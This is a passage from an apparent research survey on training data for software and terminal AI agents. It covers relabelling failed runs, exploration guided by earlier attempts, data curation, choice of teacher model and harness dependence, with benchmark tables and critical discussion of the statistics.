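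2. A second stage lists what the agent actually achieved, using only facts in the observations.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new request that the run would satisfy. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then checks whether it does. GPT-4o-mini gets up to three tries.
4. The software saves the run with its new request for SFT. It also creates a preference pair, which trains the student to favour the new pairing of request and run over the original one.

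People checked 137 accepted examples from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, and judged 97.1% valid. The gains from training Qwen2.5-7B on such examples shrank after the first round. Later rounds added failures by the newly trained student model to the earlier data.

| Round | New failed runs | Relabelled runs accepted | Test tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | None | None | 17.8 |
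| 1 | 3,000 | 2,144 | 26.5 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,710 | 27.9 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,320 | 28.2 |

The third round's gain is less than one task on a 200-task test. Ding suggests that as the agent improves, the failures that remain are harder to relabel, and the share of accepted runs did fall from 71.5% to 66.0%. But the source of the runs also changed, since GPT-3.5 produced the first 3,000 failures.

Volume alone doesn't explain the first gain, because training on the same 3,000 failures with their original requests gave only 13.9%, less than training on 500 successes. However, changing the request can remove the mistake a student needs to learn recovery. If an agent opens the 2023 tax return when the user wanted 2024, AgentHER could turn the run into a correct example of opening the 2023 return. The student would learn to open tax returns, but would have no mistake to notice or repair. The method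 is therefore more useful when ordinary demonstrations are scarce than when corrections are.

### Using earlier attempts to guide new ones

Repeated attempts at the same tasks yield fewer and fewer new solutions. In *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.1 attempted 300 programming issues five times each. One attempt per issue solved 58.4 issues on average. The second attempt added 13.1, the third 8.0, the fourth 5.1 and the fifth 3.4. Failed attempts at an issue often edited the same files.

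SWE-Trail uses the record of those attempts to decide where a new run should consider alternatives:

1. Before a new run, software reads the earlier attempts and writes rules that recognise promising moments to explore. In one case, every failed attempt had edited the code and then gone on reading without running any tests.
2. The agent starts again without seeing the record. When a rule matches, the agent proposes several next actions.
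3. The collector runs the agent's default action and one alternative for a few steps from the same saved state.
4. If one branch clearly makes better progress, the agent continues from there. Otherwise it keeps the default. Each run has at most one such comparison.
5. The student trains on the complete run, without the discarded branch.

The researchers trained a 124-billion-parameter student model on five runs per issue, whether or not those runs solved it, and averaged the results of three training runs. The scores are the percentages of issues resolved on SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks) and SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks).

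| Source of the five runs | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 63.33 | 41.22 |
| Selected from ten independent attempts | 64.11 | 41.86 |
| SWE-Trail, no earlier attempts | 63.44 | 41.95 |
| SWE-Trail, five earlier attempts | 65.67 | 42.82 |
| SWE-Trail, ten earlier attempts | 65.89 | 42.95 |
| Agent shown advice from earlier attempts | 62.00 | 38.44 |

SWE-Trail with five earlier attempts beat independent sampling by 2.33 and 1.60 points. Generating the earlier attempts also takes compute, so a fairer comparison is with the best five of ten independent runs, which reduces the lead to 1.56 and 0.96 points. Increasing the number of earlier attempts from five to ten added only 0.22 and 0.14 points, while the collector used 12.9% more tokens.

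The evidence that the record itself helps is inconclusive. SWE-Trail scored 2.22 points higher on Multilingual and 0.87 higher on Pro with the record than without it, but both 95% confidence intervals include zero (−0.2 to 4.6 and −0.8 to 2.5). A second student, Qwen3-14B-Base, also did better with the record, by 1.67 and 1.60 points, which makes a real effect more likely.

Showing the agent the advice directly produced worse training data than independent attempts. The student learned from decisions that relied on information it wouldn't have later. When Li and colleagues deleted the advice from the finished runs, the student's score rose on Pro and fell on Multilingual. This is a reason for caution about ReRail, which also deletes its hints after they influence the agent's actions.

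### Whether choosing better runs helps

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Han (2026) compared the effects of data quantity and quality using 67,074 programming runs, 32,161 of which had solved the task. Han trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 runs, chosen at random, only from those that solved the task, or by highest or lowest quality score. Runs scored higher if they were short, repeated few errors, varied their actions and used earlier observations.

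A model this small almost never fixes a real software issue, so Han measured the loss on held-out runs instead of the success rate. Doubling the training set from 500 runs to 1,000 lowered the loss by about 12.7%. Doubling it again to 2,000 lowered the loss by another 6.5% with random runs and 9.1% with high-quality ones. Choosing high-quality runs instead of random ones lowered the loss by 0.7% at 500 runs, 0.8% at 1,000 and 3.6% at 2,000. Keeping only runs that solved the task was no better than choosing runs at random.

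Only two of about a dozen comparisons between selection methods were statistically significant at the 5% level. The best runs differed significantly from the worst runs at a size of 500 ($p = 0.013$) and from the random runs at 2,000 ($p = 0.016$). With no real effects, 12 independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about 46% of the time. Neither p-value is below the threshold of about 0.004 that a standard correction for 12 comparisons would require.

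The second result also depends on the test data. Han calculated it on held-out runs that ranked in the top tenth on the quality measure used to choose the training runs. On randomly chosen held-out runs, the losses were almost identical, at 0.3943 for the model trained on the best runs and 0.3939 for the one trained on random runs. Selection seems to have made the model better only at predicting runs of the selected kind.

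A lower loss doesn't guarantee a working agent either. None of Han's fine-tuned models produced correctly formatted tool calls. The quality measure is also a poor guide for recovery data, because its most influential part lowers a run's score when the agent uses the same tool in a similar way after an error. This penalises pointless retries, but it can also penalise an agent that corrects a faulty command and runs it again.

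## How well data and training carry over to other models

Researchers usually build a training set with one student in mind and test that student in the harness that produced the runs. Anyone who wants to reuse the data or the trained agent has to ask four separate questions:

- Does the same data help a different base model?
- Does another teacher's data help the same student?
- Can the trained agent repair other agents' failures?
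- Do the gains survive a change of harness?

There is little evidence on repairing other agents' failures, although ReRail-35B-A3B beat Kimi-K3 on Kimi-K3's own failed runs when ReRail took over within 10 steps of the mistake. AgentRM, which only scores runs, also improved agents whose runs it was not trained on. Researchers have studied the other three questions in more detail, but mostly without looking at recovery.

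### The same data on different base models

For *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) created office tasks, such as choosing a supplier from several quotations. They drew 112,686 tasks from 612 occupations and fine-tuned three Qwen models on GLM-5.3's attempts at them. The table shows each model's scores before and after training. GDPval-AA is an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often a judge model prefers an agent's documents and spreadsheets to another agent's.

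| Base model | GDPval-AA (Elo) | JobBench | Workspace-Bench | OmegaUse-OfficeVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 661 → 1375 | 4.7 → 39.9 | 26.9 → 51.3 | 1.7 → 11.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 879 → 1565 | 28.9 → 62.4 | 47.1 → 56.5 | 7.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 975 → 1612 | 37.8 → 63.1 | 49.4 → 59.2 | 10.2 → 26.6 |

Every model improved on every benchmark. The smallest gained the most on three of the four, but it started lowest, and its initial Elo rating is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 363 to 792). The smallest model also needed more data than the others. After 30,000 tasks it had made 76% of its eventual gain on GDPval-AA, compared with 88% for the 35B-A3B model and 94% for the 27B model. All three come from the Qwen family, so the results don't show whether the data would help models from other families, such as Llama, as much.

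The same data can also help one base model and harm another. In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several training sets for programming agents, including SWE-Gym, a set of 491 bug-fixing runs. On SWT-Bench Verified, where agents write tests for reported bugs, SWE-Gym raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 0.2% to 0.7% but cut Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's from 9.0% to 2.8%. The 7B model's score was already too low to fall much. Hybrid-Gym, a set of 4,470 runs on tasks such as finding a function from its description, raised the 32B model's SWT-Bench Verified score to 16.9%. It also improved both models' bug fixing on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.8% to 15.0% for the 7B model and from 7.0% to 32.4% for the 32B model.

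The usefulness of a data source also depends on the training method. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), from the OpenThoughts-Agent project, ranked 95 sources of tasks by how well Qwen3-8B performed after SFT on runs from each one. pymethods2test, a source of short programming puzzles, came 85th. When the team compared eight sources for reinforcement learning, pymethods2test came first and SWE-smith, the best source for SFT, came sixth. The reinforcement learning started from a model already fine-tuned on SWE-smith runs, which may have had little left to learn from those tasks. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 15.1% to 21.7% after SFT, but only from 2.7% to 3.6% without it.

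### Recovery data on different base models

ReTerm fine-tuned only Qwen3.5-9B, and CUA-Recovery only Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Vuddanti and colleagues trained four base models for PALADIN. Without the lookup of stored remedies, PALADIN's training lowered the recovery rate by 0.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and raised it by 39.8 points for Qwen-2.5-14B, compared with training on successful runs, and the other two models fell between these extremes. If the team had tested only Qwen-2.5-14B, the training would have looked far more dependable than it is. STeP's corrections also helped one of its three base models much more than the other two.

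PALADIN used artificial failures that were not specific to any student model. Recoveries from a model's own failures might carry over less well, because another model makes different mistakes. ReRail's training set would be good for testing this, since its failures come from six agents. Repeating the fine-tuning on another model of similar size would take few resources compared with building the data.

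Newer base models may also have less to gain. On OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set of 100 terminal tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 13.7% before fine-tuning and 41.3% after Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 runs. In the ReTerm paper, Xie and colleagues measured 44.2% for Qwen3.5-9B before they trained it. The harnesses differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the newer and much smaller model started at about the level the older one reached after fine-tuning. Raoof and colleagues leave testing what their data adds to Qwen3.5 for future work.

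### Four teachers on the same tasks

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether the strongest available model is the best choice of teacher. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into terminal tasks with automatic tests. Four teachers then attempted the tasks in Terminus-2, a harness in which the agent has one terminal and writes an analysis, a plan and commands at each turn.

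The researchers selected 8,100 successful runs by each teacher, all on the same set of tasks, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B separately on each teacher's runs. The scores are the percentage of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks solved, averaged over three trials.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per run | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
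| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The model that solved the fewest tasks produced the best students at both sizes, and the one that solved the most produced the worst. However, GLM-5 solved more tasks than Qwen3.5-Plus and its larger student also did better, so the order isn't simply reversed. All the students improved a lot on their base models, which scored 2.5% and 3.4%.

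Some of these gaps are small. The 32B students of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 differ by about one task. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on three random samples of 15,000 runs from the same dataset, and the scores ranged from 17.2% to 19.9%, so a gap of less than three points between two students could easily be due to chance. The gap between Claude's and DeepSeek's students is about five points at both sizes, which is harder to attribute to chance.

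The comparison also leaves out one of a strong teacher's main advantages, because it includes only tasks that all four teachers solved. Claude's successes on tasks that DeepSeek failed don't count. In practice, a stronger teacher would supply examples of harder tasks and waste fewer attempts on the rest. The study shows that Claude's runs were worse training examples on the tasks all four solved, but it doesn't show which teacher would produce the better training set for a given budget.

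### Learning to look before acting

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to how much of the teacher's interaction with its environment each run shows. They call runs that show this interaction "environment-grounded supervision". DeepSeek-V3.2 often listed a folder, read a file before editing it and looked at the result before continuing, while Claude tended to issue a compact series of edits. A strong model can skip a check because it usually guesses a file's contents correctly, but a student that copies the edits without the check is more likely to guess wrong.

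They measure part of it with the targeted observation ratio (TOR), the share of actions that follow a look at the relevant file or folder:

$$\text{TOR} = \frac{|\{a \in \mathcal{A} : \text{some } o \in \mathcal{O} \text{ comes before } a \text{ and concerns a related path}\}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of commands that change or run something, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of commands that only inspect, such as listing a folder or printing a file. If an agent reads a script, edits it and then changes a second file without first inspecting that file or its folder, the ratio is one half. The averages were 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek. This order matches the ranking of their 32B students, but with four teachers the two orders would match by chance one time in 24.

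The measure captures inspection before an action much better than checking afterwards. If an agent edits a file, reads it back and stops, the measure does not count that final read. For recovery, that read may matter most, because it can reveal the mistake.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from changing Claude's instructions. Yang and colleagues told it to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before changing anything, and had it repeat the same 8,100 tasks. Its TOR rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its 32B student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%, close to the score of DeepSeek's student. Claude's own success rate on about 15,000 of the training tasks also rose, from 88.7% to 95.4%. The new prompt removed most of the disadvantage, so the disadvantage came more from Claude's habits in this harness than from its ability.

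In other tests, the researchers used loss masking to stop training the student on turns in which DeepSeek only looked at something. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the 8B student's from 10.5% to 3.8%. The results of those looks stayed in the input, so the student evidently has to practise asking for information as well as using it. However, this removed about 40% of the turns from training, so the researchers also ran a fairer comparison in which they masked the same number of turns each time. The score was 17.2% when they masked looks at files that the agent later acted on, 19.7% when they masked other looks, and 19.1% when they masked a random selection. These results fit the explanation, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

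The ratio doesn't reliably predict results within one teacher's runs. On about 1,100 hard tasks, the researchers trained students on DeepSeek's successful runs with high or low ratios. The 32B student scored 14.6% with the high-ratio runs, 13.8% with a random selection and 11.8% with the low-ratio runs. It scored only 12.7% with the longest successful run for each hard task, although those runs had a slightly higher average ratio (14.8%) than the high-ratio set (14.3%).

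Student models can learn the same habits from failed runs. Qwen3-32B scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed runs, about the same as after training on 8,100 of Claude's successful ones. The 8B student scored only 3.5%. Slinko and colleagues also found that a student can learn a lot from a teacher's failures, and these scores suggest that larger students are better at learning from them.

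### Did the better teacher demonstrate more recovery?

DeepSeek's runs were longer than the other teachers', so they might have been better training data because they contained more mistakes and repairs. Yang and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first compared the shortest and longest successful runs that DeepSeek produced for each of the hard tasks:

| Successful runs | Average turns | Turns with errors | 8B student (%) | 32B student (%) |
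|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 8.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 13.9 |
| Longest | 12.2 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 12.7 |

The longer runs contained more errors but didn't produce better students. This is weak evidence against the idea that students learn from recoveries, because errors make up almost the same share of turns in both sets, 30% in the shortest runs and 31% in the longest, so both students were trained on plenty of recoveries. The differences in their scores also amount to about one task.

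The researchers then kept only the 1,700 tasks on which no teacher's run had produced an error message. DeepSeek's students were still the best, at 7.9% and 19.1%, compared with 3.7% and 10.5% for Claude's, so visible errors and their repairs can't fully explain DeepSeek's advantage. Its larger student lost only 1.5 points when the training set shrank to about a fifth of its size, while the other three teachers' larger students lost 4.1 to 6.0. Among the smaller students, however, DeepSeek's lost 2.6 points and Claude's only 1.9.

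Filtering by error messages misses mistakes that produce none, such as editing the wrong file. Terminal-Bench measures only whether a student completes a task from a clean start. The experiments show that a teacher can be useful without demonstrating visible repairs, but not whether such demonstrations would help a student that has already made a mistake.

### When the stronger teacher does better

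Raoof and colleagues also found that the model best at solving tasks produced the least useful training data. They had five models attempt the same mix of tasks in Terminus-2, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 runs from each.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks (%) | OpenThoughts-TBLite (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (compressed) | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
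| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4.6 (compressed) | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.3-Codex performed best of the five teachers on these benchmarks, but its student performed worst on all three. Raoof and colleagues rank GLM-4.7 as the best teacher by a measure that weights the benchmarks equally, but Kimi K2.5 has a slightly higher plain average. Kimi's student was better at fixing bugs, while GLM-4.7's was better at the terminal tasks in TBLite, so the best teacher also depends on which tasks the student will do.

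The worst teachers in the two studies, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, are both commercial models. Developers of such models generally withhold the full reasoning, so the students may have had less of it to learn from. This can't be the main cause in Claude's case, because changing the prompt removed most of the difference.

In contrast, Zeng and colleagues found that the stronger teacher produced the stronger student. They had two teachers attempt the same 30,000 office tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B separately on each teacher's runs. GLM-5.3 has an Elo rating of 1646 on GDPval-AA, and its student reached 1483. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 is rated 1427, and its student reached 1248. Both students far exceeded the base model's 879, but the 235-point gap means that GLM-5.3's student would win about four out of five comparisons with the other student. Their confidence intervals are far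 from overlapping.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the terminal study. GLM-5.3 took an average of 60.7 turns per task, compared with 38.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although the two wrote almost the same amount of reasoning. In both experiments, the better teacher interacted more with its environment, even though it was the weaker solver in one and the stronger in the other.

The filtering also differed. Yang and colleagues kept only runs that passed the tests, so all four teachers' examples were equally successful by that standard. Most office tasks have no such tests. Zeng and colleagues mainly removed runs with repeated actions or with missing or very thin deliverables, so many of the weaker teacher's mistakes probably remained in its student's training data. A strong solver is therefore more valuable as a teacher when its work can't be checked. For the longest 5% of GLM-5.3's runs, Zeng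 and colleagues also kept only work that a judge preferred to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, which may have widened the gap slightly.

The students also resembled their teachers in how many turns they took. On GDPval tasks, GLM-5.3's student averaged 99.8 turns and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's averaged 53.8. If each turn costs money, GLM-5.3's student, the better of the two, is also more expensive to run.

### Do longer runs make better training data?

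The terminal study found no benefit from longer runs, while Raoof and colleagues and the Hybrid-Gym team both recommend them, but the studies compared different things.

In OpenThoughts-Agent, Raoof and colleagues found that dropping runs of fewer than five turns worked better than the other filters they tried. Because longer runs contain more text to learn from, they repeated the test with about 145 million tokens in each training set. One set had 9,859 runs of at least five turns, and the other had 14,470 randomly chosen runs. Training on the filtered set gave an average score of 18.0%, compared with 14.5% for the random set. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scores were 10.9% and 7.1%.

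The amount of text therefore doesn't explain the gain, but the choice of tasks might. A run that finishes in three turns usually comes from an easy task, so removing short runs also removes easy tasks. In a separate experiment, Raoof and colleagues found that choosing tasks on which GPT-5 wrote long answers raised the average score from 14.1% to 17.4%, so harder tasks may be better training material. But choosing the tasks with the shortest answers gave 16.0%, which also beat a random choice, and task difficulty alone can't easily explain that.

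For Hybrid-Gym, Xie and colleagues pooled successful runs from several kinds of task and trained one student on the longest quarter and another on the shortest. The first did much better on 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks. The two training sets very likely differed in their mix of tasks as well as in length. Runs on finding the code responsible for a reported bug averaged 52 steps, while the other three kinds averaged 27 to 29, so the longest quarter was probably mostly bug-finding. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 500 runs of one kind at a time, the model trained on bug-finding scored 9.6% on SWE-bench Verified, better than those trained on two of the other three kinds. The longest quarter also contained more text than the shortest, and the comparison didn't correct for that.

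Yang and colleagues held the tasks fixed, so theirs is the only one of the three comparisons that isolates length. But even their "shortest" runs averaged 8.9 turns, well above the five-turn cut-off in OpenThoughts-Agent. They compared runs averaging about 9 turns with runs averaging about 12, whereas Raoof and colleagues removed runs that ended almost immediately.

Together, the results suggest choosing tasks that need many steps and being wary of runs so short that they skip the checks. They give no reason to prefer a 12-turn solution to a 9-turn solution of the same task. But always keeping the shortest successful run would be a mistake for recovery data, because repairs take extra turns and the rule would tend to discard runs in which the agent made an error and corrected it.

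The length of a student's own runs also doesn't show how much it has learned. The base model in WorkFactory's main experiment took 24.9 turns per GDPval task. After training on 2,000 tasks it took 162.9, and more than a fifth of its runs hit the 250-turn limit. After 110,000 tasks it took 85.9 turns and produced much better work. The student seems to have learned to keep working first, and to work efficiently only with more training.

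### Measuring the fit between data and student

If a teacher's own score is a poor guide, researchers need another way to choose a teacher. The largest set of comparisons comes from mathematics. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers solve 5,000 problems and fine-tuned five students on each teacher's solutions, for 55 teacher-student pairings. They generated each teacher's solutions three times and averaged the results. The table shows the students' average scores on four mathematics tests for five of the teachers.

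| Teacher (own score) | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (91.1) | 29.6 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (88.3) | 22.9 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 66.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking (87.3) | 33.3 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 76.8 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B (85.2) | 33.0 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (72.7) | 18.2 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 54.1 | 14.5 |

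DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, was almost the best teacher for Qwen-3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it was 4.6 to 6.1 points behind the best for the other three students. Yang and colleagues conclude that data has to suit the individual student. That is true of some teachers, but in the full results Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, with only 4 billion parameters, came within a point of the best teacher for every student, and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was the worst for all five. A good teacher for one of these students would usually have been a good teacher for the others.

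To predict which data will suit a student, the researchers look at how the untrained student rates each token in a teacher's solution. The token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives it, and its rank is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens. Their measure of fit, the rank-surprisal ratio, divides one total by the other:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\, 100)}{\sum_k \text{surprisal}_k}$$

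A lower ratio is better. If every token in a solution has a probability of 10% and is ranked second by the student, each token's surprisal is 2.30 and the solution's ratio is 0.87. With a probability of 0.1% and a rank of 60, the ratio is 8.7, because the tokens are far from anything the student would write. The ratio is also high, about 100, for tokens to which the student already assigns 99% probability, and which teach it almost nothing. The best data is therefore somewhat surprising to the student but still made up of tokens it ranks highly.

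Across the 11 teachers, the ratio's average rank correlation with the students' results was 0.86, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. The correlation was 0.23 for the teachers' own scores and 0.49 for average surprisal alone. When rank was capped at 50 instead of 100, the ratio's correlation fell to 0.70, so some of the 0.86 may come from a cap that happens to suit these pairings.

The measure needs little data. The researchers applied it to 200 solutions from each of six teachers and picked the two teachers it ranked highest for each student. The students of the chosen teachers scored 48.3 on average, compared with 47.2 for the next-best selection method and 48.7 for a perfect choice.

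All of this concerns mathematics problems, which involve no environment, tools or observations. In a terminal run, the most useful step to learn may be a short command to read a file, which contributes only a few tokens to the total. Researchers could test whether the measure works for terminal runs without training another model, by calculating it for the four teachers in the terminal study and comparing it with the scores of their eight students.

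### Changing the harness

Student models learn the format of the runs as well as their content. For Hybrid-Gym, Xie and colleagues had several teacher models find the code responsible for reported bugs. Training on successful runs by Claude and Qwen3-235B improved the student on SWE-bench, while training on successful runs by o3-mini made it worse. O3-mini often wrote its thoughts in one turn and called a tool in the next, so the student learned to think without ever calling a tool. When the researchers joined each thought to the action after it, the same runs became useful.

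A harness sets many such conventions, including how an agent calls its tools, what it sees of the results and how it submits its work. In *CoTrace* (2026), researchers improved an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B by changing the harness and the model in turn. They then tested each model on the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite, both with mini-swe-agent, a simple harness by other developers, and with the harness the model had ended up with during the project. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved.

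| Model | mini-swe-agent | Project's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.7 | 37.3 |
| After SFT | 24.7 | 35.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 41.0 |

The same fine-tuned model scored 35.0% in its own harness but 24.7% in mini-swe-agent. It ended without submitting a patch on 64 issues in its own harness, compared with 155 in mini-swe-agent. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from failing to submit a patch, and much less from failing to find the bug.

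The table also shows that SFT made the model worse than its base in both harnesses, although it had improved results on the project's own terminal tasks. Only reinforcement learning gave gains that carried over. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the project's original harness, the base model solved an average of 18.7 of 89 tasks, the SFT model 18.3, and the model trained with reinforcement learning about one more than the base. That test also changes the tasks, so the harness may not explain the lack of gains.

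Smaller changes to a harness can leave the gains from training intact. The researchers tested the first fine-tuned model with the original harness and a revised version, and with each it solved four more of the 102 tasks than it had before training. The two versions shared most of their design, whereas mini-swe-agent was developed separately.

The harness that produced the training data may matter too. In one version, *CoTrace* trained on 149 to 308 successful runs per round, collected from many candidate harnesses, and none of the three updates improved the model. Another version used only 30 to 50 runs per round from the harness currently in use, and two of its five updates improved the model, for a gain of six tasks in total. But the smaller sets also contained fresh runs and at most one run per task, so matching the harness may explain only part of the difference.

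The recipe also depended on the base model. With Qwen3.5-4B, the current harness produced only two or three usable successes per round, and none of the SFT updates helped. Reinforcement learning raised the number of tasks the same model solved from 67 to 79.

ReTerm's results are more encouraging for recovery training. Its agent outperformed the base model under each of four harnesses, by 6.7 to 14.6 points depending on the harness, or 6 to 13 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Like the CoTrace model whose gains carried over, the agent was trained with reinforcement learning as well as SFT. The scores cover whole tasks, so they don't show whether recovery itself carried over or only the agent's general skill at terminal work.

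Training in more than one harness might make an agent less dependent on any of them. Zeng and colleagues collected 94,077 of their runs in Stirrup, the harness for GDPval-AA, and the other 18,609 in Claude Code, the harness for the other three benchmarks. Their students improved in both harnesses. They didn't train a student on Stirrup runs alone, so it's unclear how much adding the Claude Code runs contributed. They also didn't test the students in a harness that was new to them.
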